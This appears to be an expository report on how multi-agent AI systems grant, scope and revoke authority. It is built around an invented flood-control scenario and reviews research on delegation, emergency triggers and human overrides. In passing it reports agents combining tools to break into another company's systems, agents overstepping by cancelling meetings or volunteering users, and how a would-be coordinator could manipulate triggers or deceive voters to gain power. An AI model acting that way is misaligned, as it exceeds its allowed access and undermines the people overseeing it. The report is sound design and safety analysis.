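# Granting, limiting and withdrawing authority among AI agents that act as a group

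## What it means for one agent to hold authority over others

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents that work on a shared problem or in a shared environment. An agent here is a program that pursues a task over many steps and acts on something outside itself. Most new agents run on a large language model and act through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or the controls of a machine. Any such group needs a way to settle who decides what. The agents can bargain, vote or follow a plan that a human wrote beforehand, or one agent can decide for the rest, permanently or for a while. Groups use this last arrangement especially in a crisis, when there is no time to reach agreement. It raises old political questions about who appoints the agent in charge, what it may do, who watches it, and how the others get their powers back.

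Authority is a recognised power to decide or act for others. Recognition distinguishes it from the ability to do so. An agent that gets hold of another agent's password can issue commands in that agent's name, and the commands will work, but it has no authority to issue them.

*Agency Reasoning* (Reynolds and Tan, 2018) describes authority in the law of agency as an agent's power to change the legal position of the principal it acts for. When a broker with authority to sell signs a contract, for example, the signature binds the principal. The principal grants this power by its own act, separate from any contract between the two (a power of attorney within a family may involve no contract at all), and can withdraw it at will, even if doing so breaks a contract. American legal doctrine also puts the agent under the principal's control. Reynolds and Tan doubt that this control amounts to much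 more than the power to withdraw authority, or whatever terms an accompanying contract contains. If they are right, a principal that cannot withdraw authority has given up most of its control over the agent.

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an outsider with no reason to doubt an agent's authority can hold the principal to what the agent agreed. Withdrawing authority without announcing it may therefore do little good, since the people who deal with the agent go on trusting it. Software agents are not legal persons and the doctrine does not simply transfer to them, but the other agents still need to know that the authority has ended.

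### An invented flood

An invented case serves as the example throughout. Eight agents run a region's water defences for its public water board. Three each run a reservoir, three each run a pumping station, one manages the power supply and one sends out public warnings. Normally, each agent makes the decisions about its own installation, and they decide jointly on anything that affects several installations, such as how fast a reservoir can release water towards a pumping station downstream. Then the river rises too fast for them to negotiate. One of the reservoir agents, A, becomes coordinator for six hours, which gives it authority to direct the others. A delegates authority over the three pumping stations to agent B, and B delegates authority over one of those stations to agent C.

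The board is the principal here. The act or record that makes A coordinator is a grant. It is an emergency grant because a crisis justifies it and it should end when the crisis does. The board, A, B and C form a delegation chain. Under the rule of attenuation, an agent can pass on no more authority than it holds, so C cannot end up with more authority than B had.

A grant like A's goes through five stages: decision, grant, use, end and reversion. Someone decides that the situation requires a coordinator and chooses one. The grant fixes what the holder may do and for how long. The holder then uses its authority, under whatever oversight exists. The grant ends when its time runs out or someone withdraws it. In reversion, powers, information and control of equipment go back to the agents that had them before.

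### Power, permission, obligation and ability

Suppose that in its second hour A tries to order the warnings agent to tell a town to evacuate. This raises four questions: whether A can get the message through, whether the message counts as an order, whether A is allowed to give it, and whether the warnings agent then has to do anything. The answers can differ, and much of the confusion about "what an agent is authorised to do" comes from treating them as one question.

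*A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, 1996) supplied much of the vocabulary. It describes how an institution's rules and conventions make one act count as another, as when a raised hand at an auction counts as a bid. An agent has institutional power when its acts, usually because of a role it holds, create new facts inside the institution in this way. For example, a meeting closes when the chair declares it closed, but not when anyone else says the same words.

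An agent can have the power to do something without having permission or being able to do it. *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, by Artikis and Sergot, illustrates this with an example that Jones and Sergot took from the philosopher Makinson. A priest is not permitted to marry a couple when only one of them belongs to his religion, unless both promise to bring up their children in it. If he marries them without the promise, they are still married, but his superiors can punish him. If he is too ill to perform the ceremony, he still has the power to marry people.

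Artikis and Sergot write the distinction into working rules for NetBill, a protocol through which software agents buy and sell digital goods. They try two versions of the rule on price quotes. In the first, a merchant has the power to send any consumer a quote, but has permission only if the consumer asked for one or the merchant has sent that consumer fewer than ten unsolicited quotes. An eleventh unsolicited quote therefore breaks the rules and the merchant pays a fine, but the consumer can still accept the quote and form a contract. In the second version, the merchant has no power to quote until a consumer asks. An unsolicited quote within the limit of ten is still permitted, but the consumer cannot turn it into a contract.

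Anyone who writes limits for a coordinator must decide whether each one restricts its permission or its power. Say the board does not want A to open a spillway above a town before the warnings agent has sounded the alarm. If the rule limits A's permission, an early order still takes effect, so the gate opens and somebody answers for it later. If the rule limits A's power, an early order is void, and the agent at the gate should ignore it. Limiting permission avoids delay but relies on the later penalty to deter A. A NetBill merchant has a bank account from which to take a fine, but it is much less clear what penalty would restrain an AI agent. This is a reason to place the most important limits on the agent's power or, better, its ability. However, a limit on power protects the town only if the agent at the gate can tell whether the alarm has sounded.

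Under these rules, a message creates an obligation only if its sender has the power to create one. A consumer that accepts a quote must pay if it has the power to accept at that time. Similarly, when the warnings agent receives a message from A, it must know whether A is still coordinator to tell whether the message is an order or a suggestion.

In NetBill, powers belong to roles and end when an agent gives up its role. This can also take a power away from another agent. If a merchant gives up its role after sending a valid quote, the consumer can no longer accept that quote, even though it has not expired. The equivalent for the flood agents would be a rule that cancels A's unexecuted orders as soon as A stops being coordinator. The opposite rule, which lets existing orders stand, is just as easy to write. Someone has to choose between them, preferably before a change of coordinator leaves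 a gate half open.

Some powers let an agent give powers to others. Jones, Artikis and Pitt, in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, hold that a reasonably complete model of a rule-governed group of agents must include norms about power as well as obligations and permissions. One of their examples is the power to appoint others to roles that carry powers themselves. The board uses this power when it makes A coordinator, and A uses a similar one when it hands the pumping stations to B. Each appointment also extends the set of acts that count as the principal's own. Philosophers call this proxy agency. In an example from Ludwig's *Proxy Agency* (2017), a corporation files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers. Likewise, if A has the warnings agent announce an evacuation, the board has announced an evacuation, even if no board member knew about it at the time.

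In computer security, "permission" usually means that a system will carry out a request, which this report calls ability. An access-control list can therefore be correct even when nobody has decided who holds authority.

### Why a delegated task is not yet delegated authority

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) argued that a theory of cooperation has to start from two matching attitudes, in which one agent delegates a goal and another adopts it. They restated the basic framework in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), where an agent delegates when it needs or likes another agent's action and includes that action in its own plan. Weak delegation needs no communication, because the first agent relies on what the second was going to do anyway, as the power-supply agent might count on a pumping station to run slowly at night. Strict delegation requires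 an agreement in which the second agent knows that the first relies on it, accepts the task and commits to doing it.

Tasks also differ in how much they leave open. "Run pump 2 at full speed until four o'clock" is a closed task, while "Keep the water at the lower bridge under four metres" is an open one, because the delegate must also look for possible plans and choose between them. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this the delegate's discretion. An instruction of the form "if it proves necessary, do this" goes further, because the delegate also decides whether action has become necessary. They regard some openness as unavoidable, mainly because the agent that delegates often lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge that a full instruction would need. This reason applies very well to floods. They also acknowledge that a more capable delegate obeys less literally and is more likely to do something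 that nobody expected. It may do more than the task, replace the plan with one that it considers better, or drop the task to serve an interest that the delegating agent had overlooked.

Every delegation also raises the question of who checks the result. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities: the delegate, a third agent, the delegating agent, or nobody.

This theory is about helpful agents and deliberately leaves out delegates with goals of their own, so all the overreach it describes is well meant. It is also mostly about what the delegate itself will do, and being given a task does not give an agent authority over others. If A only asks B to get the water down, B can adjust its own equipment and send requests to the other stations. Once A has given B authority over the stations, B's messages to them are orders. The law has a similar case of a task without authority. As Reynolds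 and Tan point out, an estate agent has a job to do for the seller and may owe the seller duties of loyalty, but normally has no authority to conclude the sale.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, make a similar distinction for current AI systems in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They object that existing systems treat delegation as splitting a job into pieces, when it also assigns responsibility and authority, and with those, accountability for what happens. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without stopping to think about them. They write that safety training and system instructions set the width of this zone in present AI agents. A wide zone is dangerous in a long chain of delegation, because a small misunderstanding at the top can pass through every link unquestioned.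 They propose agents that recognise an ambiguous request and challenge it or ask a human.

Good engineering can ease the tension between speed and checking, but probably can't remove it. The flood agents gave up their ordinary arrangement for speed, and the board appointed a coordinator so that they could stop debating each step. The group loses that speed if C queries everything B passes down, but C has to query some of it to catch A's mistakes before they reach the pumps.

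### When power and ability come apart

An agent may lack the means to use its authority, or be able to do things it has no authority to do. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, give a method for finding both faults in a design before anyone runs it. They point to the incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They note that agents permitted to use tools for a task may combine the tools' effects to get past the boundaries the designers intended.

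Their model has two layers. The lower layer is a Petri net, a standard way to draw a process. Tokens sit in places, and an action can happen only when the places that feed it hold enough tokens. An agent has the ability to perform an action if the net assigns the action to that agent and the required tokens are in place. The upper layer is a list of the powers and duties each agent currently holds, and rules that add or delete entries when an action occurs. Power on this layer is institutional power in Jones and Sergot's sense, so it corresponds to authority as defined above.

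In their worked example, an owner leaves goods with a broker, who has a mandate to sell them that the owner can terminate. If the broker becomes insolvent, the mandate lapses and a creditor can seize the goods. (A real dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection inspired the example, but Marino and colleagues do not claim to model actual consignment law.) The broker's position changes as follows.

| Point in the process | Power to sell | Ability to sell | Fault |
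|---|---|---|---|
| Before the owner gives the instruction to sell | Yes | Not yet | None |
| After the instruction | Yes | Yes | None |
| After the sale | Yes | No | Ungrounded power |
| After the instruction and then insolvency, before any sale | No | Yes | Illegitimate ability |

The sale uses up the token that stands for the goods, so the broker can never sell again. No rule deletes the broker's power to sell at that point, so the power remains until the owner terminates the mandate or the broker goes bankrupt. Marino and colleagues call this an ungrounded power. Insolvency produces the reverse, an illegitimate ability. A rule deletes the broker's power at once, but the broker can still sell because the goods are still available and the token for the mandate is still in place. Only termination by the owner removes that token.

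Two conditions rule these faults out. A design is legitimate if, whenever an agent can perform an action now, it holds a power that covers the action:

can do now ⇒ holds the power

It is grounded if, whenever an agent holds a power or a duty, there is still some way for that agent to exercise or fulfil it, now or later:

holds the power or duty ⇒ could still act on it

The first row of the table is in order because of the words "or later". A power is grounded even before the time comes to use it, which matters for standby emergency powers because they go unused most of the time. Duties can also fail the second condition. If the creditor seizes the goods after the owner has told the broker to sell them, the broker still has a duty to sell them even though they are gone.

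Marino and colleagues then prove that an illegitimate ability can be removed only by changing the process, and an ungrounded power only by changing the rules. In their model the rules react to actions and never prevent them, so changing the rules cannot take away an ability. Granting the missing power would formally resolve the first fault, but they count this as a repair only if something independent justifies the extra authority. For the broker, they add a rule that deletes the power to sell once the sale has happened, and they redraw the process so that insolvency uses up the mandate token. Sale, termination and seizure all remain possible after these changes, which is important to check because a process in which nobody can do anything would also satisfy both conditions.

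The proof depends on the assumption that rules never block an action. In many real systems, a machine checks the rules before it obeys. In the model, that check is part of the process, and someone has to build it in. Designers can still learn from this that an entry reading "mandate ended" stops nothing unless some part of the system checks it. Marino and colleagues worked out their repair by hand on one small example and leave automatic repair of larger systems to future work.

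Suppose A's six hours run out, and the board removes A from the record as coordinator but does nothing else. A still has the credentials it used to open gates at the other two reservoirs, B's commands still reach the pumps, and C still runs its station. All three now have abilities they have no authority to use, and it takes only one agent that missed the news, or is in the middle of a long task, for one of those abilities to be used.

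Suppose instead that the board cancels the credentials and leaves the record alone. In the broker's case, a power without means is nearly harmless, but only within the process as drawn. If the owner later left a second box of goods, a step that the net does not contain, the old power to sell would cover them without anyone having decided that it should. A coordinator's leftover power is worse, because much of A's ability lies in other agents' readiness to do what it asks, whereas the broker's lay in the goods on the shelf. As long as the record names A, the agents that consult it will treat A's messages as orders and open the gates themselves, with their own credentials. A thus regains much of the ability that the board took away. Withdrawing authority therefore requires dealing with both the power and the ability, and reaching the agents that obey as well as the agent that commands.

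A design can meet both conditions and still leave an agent with authority after the reason for granting it has gone. If the river falls after two hours, A keeps its power for the next four. Both conditions still hold, because A can use the power and the power covers A's abilities. This problem, called lingering authority, also occurs with coding agents. Comparing powers with abilities cannot detect it, because neither condition includes the reason for the grant.

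## Declaring an emergency and deciding who takes charge

The water board made agent A the coordinator because it expected one agent to decide well enough, and faster than eight. Researchers have tested only parts of this expectation on groups of language-model agents. Three experiments from 2026 seem at first to conflict. In one, groups with a leader did far better than groups without one. In the other two, agents did better when nobody could reject their work or assign them roles.

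### Does the group need a coordinator?

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups that live off a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake. In the simulation, AgentElect, eight agents harvest for up to six cycles. What they leave doubles on average, and the simulation ends early if they take nearly everything. Each cycle begins with an election, in which four candidates propose harvesting policies and the other agents vote. Every agent then receives the winner's policy in its prompt and decides privately how much to take. Only the leader sees what each agent took. It reports to the group, truthfully or not, and opens a discussion.

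The researchers gave the candidates different characters, from altruists, which put the group's harvest above their own, to competitors, which try to end up ahead of everyone else. They also ran groups with one permanent leader and groups with no leader. Across 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than leaderless groups and lasted 128.6% longer. They harvested 16.7% more than groups with a permanent leader.

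The average for permanent leaders combines good leaders with bad ones. When the agents ran on GPT-4o and were told to be truthful, groups under a permanent "prosocial" leader, which cared about the group's harvest, took 221 units. Groups with elected leaders took 179, and leaderless groups took 118. Groups under a permanent competitive leader took 101 and usually emptied the lake in the first cycle. Elections therefore seem to have helped mainly by protecting groups from bad leaders. A group that already knows which agent would lead well may gain nothing from a vote, although in larger groups running GPT-4.1, one set of elected candidates did better than the permanent prosocial leader.

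The gain is hard to credit entirely to leadership. The leaderless groups contained only neutral agents, but half the agents in the elected groups were candidates with their own characters, some of them generous, so part of the gain may come from more restrained harvesters. The leader also had much less power than A, since it could propose a policy and argue for it but couldn't limit anyone's catch.

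In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tested a stronger power, which let a manager reject another agent's work and require that agent to revise it, at most twice per report. Two teams of five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) each wrote a report on each of 43 gaming laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. The manager had this power in one team but could only comment in the other, "flat" team. Both teams used the same models in the same roles.

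A panel of five models scored the reports from 1 to 5. The flat teams' reports averaged 4.72 for usefulness, against 4.62 for the others, and also scored slightly higher for clarity. Both differences are small, but the teams whose manager had authority took 34.3% longer and used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

The problem came from the revisions. In the teams with authority, the writer's first drafts were indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports in length, vocabulary and hedging. When the manager demanded changes, the writer typically kept 88% of its draft and added qualifications such as "may" and "could". Two human readers compared 20 pairs of reports and chose the flat team's version in 21 of the 39 choices that were not ties. That split is too nearly even to confirm the models' verdict.

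Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should be able to send work back only when it can verify something. Their results are stronger evidence against unverifiable criticism than for the benefit of verification, because nearly every report already had the checkable facts right, such as the size of the memory, and the manager had nothing to correct. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of an order to revise from the effect of revising, because the flat teams' writers never revised.

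*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared two ways of organizing a group of agents. In the coordinated groups, a leader divided up the work. It read the task and assigned a role to each of the other agents, which then worked in parallel. In the sequential groups, agents worked in a fixed order. Each saw the finished work of the agents before it, then chose its own role or sat out. With sixteen agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential groups scored 0.875 on a quality scale from 0.25 to 1, and the coordinated groups scored 0.767. DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5 showed gaps of about 12%.

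The title overstates the results. Someone still had to impose the order in which the agents worked. In a pilot with a weaker model, the coordinator's groups scored 0.640, well above groups whose agents announced their intentions before choosing roles (0.510) or chose simultaneously, knowing only the history of earlier tasks (0.503). Whether free roles helped also depended on the model. In a separate comparison with fixed roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5% better when roles were free and GLM-5 did 9.6% worse.

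What the agents lacked in each case explains these results reasonably well. In AgentElect, each agent gains by taking more while the group loses, and no agent sees the others' choices in time to respond. A shared plan helps with both problems. The laptop writer had no such conflict and already had the analysis, so the manager could add little except opinion. In Dochkina's sequential groups, each agent could see the gaps the others had left, whereas the coordinator had to guess at the start which agents would be needed. A coordinator is probably most useful when the effects of the agents' actions add up and the agents cannot watch each other closely enough to adjust. Floods are like this, because releases from three reservoirs can each be safe alone but together flood a town.

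However, none of the three experiments tests a crisis. Late answers never become worthless, and no group switches to a coordinator halfway through its work and then back. Dochkina's ranking could easily reverse if speed mattered. Sixteen agents working in sequence need sixteen turns, while a coordinator and fifteen parallel workers need two, and a larger group would still need only two. Dochkina lists the delay from working in sequence as a limitation and leaves incident response to future work. Some tests removed agents from groups of 32 or replaced the models behind a quarter of the agents, and quality recovered within one round. This is useful evidence about losing members, but the tests had no deadline.

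Another limitation of AgentElect is that its leader faces a new election every cycle, while a coordinator that holds power for a whole crisis does not. Experiments on agents with unequal power are more relevant to how such a coordinator might behave.

### When waiting costs more than a worse decision

Even if a coordinator would help, the group still has to know when to stop negotiating. Research on adjustable autonomy addresses a simpler version of this problem, in which an agent chooses whether to make a decision itself or pass it to someone better placed, usually a human.

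*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the problem of deciding when a software assistant should act without its user's answer. The researchers encountered it in Electric Elves, a system they built for their research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had an assistant called Friday that rescheduled meetings, offered its user as a speaker and ordered lunch. Friday learned from examples when to ask its user. If the user didn't answer, it waited indefinitely, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. When the limit passed, one Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give.

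A fixed time limit fails because it ignores the harm a wrong decision would do. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps for handing a decision over and taking it back. They write "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone" as H(5)A. A sequence can also include a step D, which changes the plan to allow more time, for example by postponing a meeting.

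The value of a decision is its expected quality minus the cost of having waited for it. If the agent asks a human and takes the decision back at time T, the expected value is:

∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q(human) − W(t)] dt + (chance of no answer by T) × [Q(agent) − W(T)]

Here P(t) describes how likely the human is to answer at time t, Q is the quality of each party's decision, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. The integral covers cases where the human answers in time, and the rest of the formula covers cases where the human doesn't.

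Suppose A must choose how fast to release water. On a scale of 0 to 100, its own choice scores 60 and the duty engineer's scores 90. The engineer takes ten minutes to answer on average, with about a one-in-ten chance of answering in any minute. Waiting lowers the score, slowly at first and then faster as the river rises. In a slow flood, the loss after t minutes is 0.1 × t² points, or 2.5 points after five minutes and 22.5 after fifteen.

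Waiting another minute gives A a one-in-ten chance of gaining 30 points, an expected gain of about 3 points. It also loses A about 0.2 × t points, where t is the number of minutes A has already waited. The expected gain and the loss are equal after fifteen minutes, so A should ask, wait that long and then decide alone. If the loss grows ten times as fast, A should wait only a minute and a half.

| Strategy | Value in a slow flood | Value in a fast flood |
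|---|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 60 | 60 |
| Ask, and wait as long as it takes | 70 | −110 |
| Ask, then decide alone at the best time | 74 | 62 |

(The table assumes that the damage from waiting has no upper limit. Scerri and colleagues assume that it stops growing at some deadline.)

Even an unlimited wait is better than a hasty decision in the slow flood, but it is disastrous in the fast flood. A may also be able to gain time by diverting water into a storage basin. If this delays the harm from waiting by ten minutes, doing it at minute fifteen of the slow flood is worth about 7 points, so A should do it if using the basin loses fewer points than that.

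The group can use the same reasoning to decide when to appoint a coordinator, with agreement among the eight agents replacing the engineer's answer and the coordinator's decision replacing A's own. The agents should keep negotiating as long as the chance of agreeing in the next minute, multiplied by how much better the agreed plan would be than the coordinator's, exceeds what the group loses by waiting that minute.

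The result depends heavily on how A rates its own judgement. If A values its own choice at 85 instead of 60, it will stop waiting for the engineer after two and a half minutes, even in the slow flood. The calculation includes no check that would show 85 was too high. Scerri and colleagues ran a version of their method around the clock for months and report that it made sensible decisions, but they also let users forbid or require particular actions regardless of the calculated result. The board could likewise rule that A may never order an evacuation alone, however long the engineer takes.

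### Who may declare, and on what evidence

Letting the same agent declare an emergency and take charge of it would be a mistake, even if that agent is honest. An agent that overrates its own judgement will sincerely conclude that the group cannot wait, so the most self-confident agents will become coordinator most often.

Yet A may well be the first to notice the danger, since its reservoir lies upstream. A sensible rule lets any agent raise the alarm but leaves the declaration to others. If A might become coordinator, its vote should not count towards declaring the emergency. The group then loses one informed judge, which is a small loss if several others remain.

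Someone also has to say beforehand what counts as an emergency. Fire services already define in advance which events change their tasks. Stolpe and Hannay's *On the Adaptive Delegation and Sequencing of Actions* analyses the procedure that a small volunteer fire department in East Aurora follows at a house fire. Most tasks come in a set order, but the crew removes windows or cuts holes in the roof only after a flashover, when the heat in an enclosed space sets nearly everything alight at once. The firefighters therefore know in advance which event changes the plan and how to respond. Stolpe and Hannay point out that people under acute stress get the order and delegation of tasks wrong even when they have a checklist. The procedure does not give anyone new authority, but a group of agents could use the same kind of agreed trigger to decide when authority changes.

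For the flood, the trigger could be that the river at the upper bridge has risen by half a metre within an hour and the agents have failed to agree on releases within ten minutes. The second condition is needed because high water alone does not justify a coordinator if the eight agents are coping. An agent that wants to be coordinator could abuse either condition, by dragging out the negotiation or by releasing enough water to raise the river itself. The group should rely on gauges that the likely coordinator doesn't control and keep a record of who held up the agreement.

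A fixed trigger also misses emergencies its designers did not foresee, such as a landslide into a reservoir on a dry day. The board needs a separate power to declare an emergency on its own judgement. Such a declaration should leave at least as full a record as an automatic one.

The group then needs a coordinator, which it could elect. AgentElect is somewhat encouraging, because its voters mostly chose candidates that cared about the group and often gave competitive candidates no votes. But when Faulkner and colleagues let agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash deceive each other, self-interested candidates won considerable support. The voters could also learn from earlier cycles, whereas a crisis may allow only one vote.

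The group could also choose a coordinator by auction. Electric Elves used auctions to find speakers for research meetings, with each user's agent, called a Friday, bidding according to the user's ability and willingness. Bids could arrive over several days, so the auctioneer had to weigh waiting for a better speaker against giving the speaker enough time to prepare. An auction for coordinator would involve a similar delay and would rely on the candidates' opinions of themselves. A ranked list that the board draws up before an emergency avoids both problems. The group appoints the highest-ranked agent that it can reach and whose own installation isn't in trouble.

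### How many approvals

Requiring more approvals prevents false alarms but delays or blocks the response to real emergencies. Suppose only one alarm in a hundred is real, and three approvers judge every alarm independently. Each approver wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten and fails to confirm one real emergency in ten before it is too late.

| Approvals required | False alarms that lead to a declaration | Real emergencies missed | Share of declarations that are false |
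|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 96% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 74% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 12% |

If two approvals out of three are enough to declare an emergency, about three declarations in four are still false, even though each approver is right nine times out of ten, because real emergencies are so rare in this example. To make most declarations genuine, a designer has to require all three approvals, and the group then misses more than a quarter of real emergencies.

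The right number of approvals depends on how much harm each mistake would do. After a false alarm, the flood agents spend a few hours under a coordinator that knows less about each installation than the agent there. If an emergency is missed, a town may be destroyed. This favours requiring few approvals, but only if the coordinator's powers are narrow and end reliably. If A could use a false alarm to gain control that the board would struggle to take back, the board should require more approvals.

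The number of approvals required can depend on the action. One might be enough for A to coordinate releases from the reservoirs, while an evacuation might require three. Alternatively, A could start work with one approval and lose its powers after fifteen minutes unless a second approver agrees, so part of the decision would depend on the rules for renewal.

This arithmetic assumes that the approvers make independent mistakes. Three agents that run on the same model and read the same gauge tend to be wrong together, so three approvals from them may be little more reliable than one. It would be better to ask a pumping station that measures its own water level and a human who can look at a camera.

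Floods also cut communications, so the rules must cover approvers that do not answer. Counting silence as refusal can leave the group without a coordinator when a cable is cut, while counting it as consent lets anyone who cuts the cable take charge. The board can reduce both risks by requiring a fixed number of explicit approvals from a larger pool, such as any two of six approvers in different places.

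### Breaking the glass

Hospitals face a similar problem when a doctor urgently needs the records of a patient who has not given that doctor access. Many computer systems allow "break-glass" access for such cases, a name that recalls the glass over a fire alarm. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) proposes a version of this access.

1. The doctor logs in, identifies the patient biometrically and uses medical devices to measure signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen.
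2. A program applies fixed rules to these readings to determine which emergencies are under way, such as a stroke or a lack of oxygen.
3. A table that medical policy has fixed in advance links each emergency to labels on the patient's records. The labels for the current emergencies define what the doctor may see.
4. A separate authority checks the request and signs a token, a digital pass that names the doctor, the patient, the permitted labels and the time at which it expires.
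5. The records system releases only the matching records and logs the use of the token, so that someone can review it later.

The patient's earlier refusals have no effect, because Muslim and Grégoire do not want an old or forgotten instruction to block urgent care. The doctor starts the process but does not declare the emergency or choose the records. The same steps would suit the flood agents, with river gauges replacing the medical devices and a list of the gates that A may direct replacing the labels.

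Muslim and Grégoire tested how much the design withholds, using artificial records and six simulated emergencies. The design withheld between 78% of a record (for a trauma case) and 95.5% (for low blood sugar), which is good evidence that the release is narrow. But the test did not involve doctors treating patients, so it does not show how often the withheld part would have mattered. A coordinator with too narrow a grant could likewise find that the one gate it needs is not on its list.

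The separate signature is also a weak check, because the signing authority receives the program's conclusion about the emergency and a digest of the readings (a short fingerprint that can expose later tampering), but not the readings themselves. It can check who is making the request and what is being requested, but it has little basis for disagreeing that the patient is having a stroke. If the board wants a second opinion on the flood, its approvers need to see the gauge readings or, preferably, have readings of their own.

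Because the process begins with measurements, a broken device can shut the doctor out. This is a serious worry in floods, which tend to destroy gauges. A person needs to be able to declare an emergency without measurements.

### Keeping the override in human hands

In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026), only people hold the emergency power. The broker is a program that stands between AI agents and the cloud systems they manage. The agents have no credentials for changing anything. An agent proposes a change, and a separate system certifies it. The broker creates a short-lived credential and carries out the change only after checking the certificate and the target's current state.

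If the broker cannot find out whether someone has revoked a certificate, it refuses the change, which He and Yu call failing closed. In their tests, the broker began refusing every request after five seconds without contact with the revocation service. This protects against an attacker who cuts the connection, but it also stops legitimate changes when something has already gone wrong.

A human operator can then sign an emergency override. The broker checks the signature against the administrators' keys and acts only if a separate emergency policy allows the change. Every override triggers an alert and leaves a permanent record. The agents never hold the credentials for this route, so an agent that has gone wrong or is following malicious instructions cannot declare an emergency to escape its limits. The policy check also restrains the operators, whom He and Yu do not assume to be trustworthy.

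He and Yu tested the ordinary route against nine kinds of attack or failure, with 1,000 cases of each, and the broker blocked every unauthorised change. They did not test the override. As they describe it, the override also passes through the broker, so operators would need another way in if the broker failed.

The broker's own checks typically added only 28 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 137 milliseconds on Amazon's cloud. Waiting for a human to sign can take much longer. In the fast flood above, an engineer who takes ten minutes to answer is far too slow, so a rule that only a human may sign would leave the group without a coordinator when it needs one most.

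The board can avoid some of this by signing a grant in advance. The grant would make the highest-ranked available agent on the board's list coordinator, but only when the agreed trigger occurs and two approvers confirm it. People would still decide which powers exist and who may receive them. They would no longer judge whether this particular flood justifies using those powers, so it makes sense to alert the engineer at once and let her cancel the grant. The board can still require a signature at the time for slower emergencies and for the most dangerous powers.

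### When the exception becomes routine

The main objection to any easy override is that people start to use it for ordinary work. If using the override takes ten seconds and asking permission takes an hour, a busy doctor will use the override. The log fills with harmless cases, so reviewers stop reading it closely and have trouble telling a harmful case from the rest.

Neither proposal establishes how often this happens in hospitals. Muslim and Grégoire simulated their emergencies, and He and Yu give no figures for how often operators use overrides. A designer who wants to copy break-glass access should therefore ask for usage records from a working hospital before assuming that alerts and logs keep it rare.

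Software agents can fall into the habit. One Friday agent in Electric Elves postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a rule that it had learned correctly, and each delay seemed minor, but the rule ignored the growing nuisance to everyone else. An agent that weighs each emergency declaration separately could make the same mistake, without the embarrassment or fatigue that might stop a person.

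The board can make the override less attractive by speeding up the ordinary process. If the flood agents keep declaring emergencies because their negotiations take twenty minutes, the board should shorten the negotiations. It can also count declarations and require a human signature for any after, say, the second in a month. The count should include declarations that turned out well, since an agent that often gets useful results from emergency powers has the strongest reason to ask for them again.

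Penalties for false alarms are harder to get right. A harsh penalty would make approvers hesitate in a real flood, and with alarms as unreliable as those in the table, even careful approvers will often be wrong. Reviewers should ask whether the declaration was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. They need a record, made before the outcome was known, of the gauge readings, the state of the negotiations and each approver's reasons.

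## Writing the grant: scope, conditions and onward delegation

A's grant has to be clear when the board signs it, because nobody will have time to settle what it means during a flood. Machines must also be able to apply it, since a pump's controller has to accept or refuse an order without asking what the board meant.

### What the grant contains

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant from an approval, which confirms a sensitive operation or widens an existing grant. A usable grant needs eight fields. A's grant for a flood that begins at noon might look like this.

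| Field | Entry in A's grant |
|---|---|
| Holder | Agent A, identified by a cryptographic key that only A can use |
| Principal | The regional water board |
| Powers | Set release rates, set pump speeds, order the spillway opened, order an evacuation |
| Resources | The gates of the three reservoirs, the pumps of the three stations, the spillway, the warnings agent |
| Conditions | A spillway order is void until the alarm has sounded; an evacuation order is void without the duty engineer's approval |
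| Budget | 30 gate changes at each reservoir and 40 speed changes at each pumping station |
| End | 18:00 |
| Onward delegation | Pump speeds only, to agents on the board's list, through at most two further steps |

Deciding how finely to describe an agent's powers is hard. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority, because it learns what it needs along the way. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, prefer to limit the resources an agent can reach, since it may come up with actions nobody thought to list. Water defences are an easier case than office software. A gate can do little except open and close, so the board can list both the actions and the equipment.

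An O'Reilly article, whose author is developing a token format of this kind, suggests that a grant also state its purpose. Reading a financial report to summarise it for an executive is different from reading it to send figures to an outside charting service, even though the agent and the data are the same. A stated purpose would help A interpret its grant and help reviewers judge A's actions afterwards. It would do less to restrain A at the time, because a pump controller can't check whether A is changing the speed to limit flooding.

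The right to delegate needs its own field because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, an agent may be able to do a job without being able to judge whether another agent can. They suggest "meta-permissions" that limit which permissions an agent may pass on, and an outside verifier for an agent that can't assess its delegates. The board's list provides this verification in advance.

### Six kinds of delegation

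Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, distinguish six kinds of delegation.

| Kind | What it allows | Example from the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The delegate acts for the delegator without constraints | A may do whatever the board may do |
| Scoped | The delegate receives only some of the delegator's actions or resources | B controls pumps but no gates |
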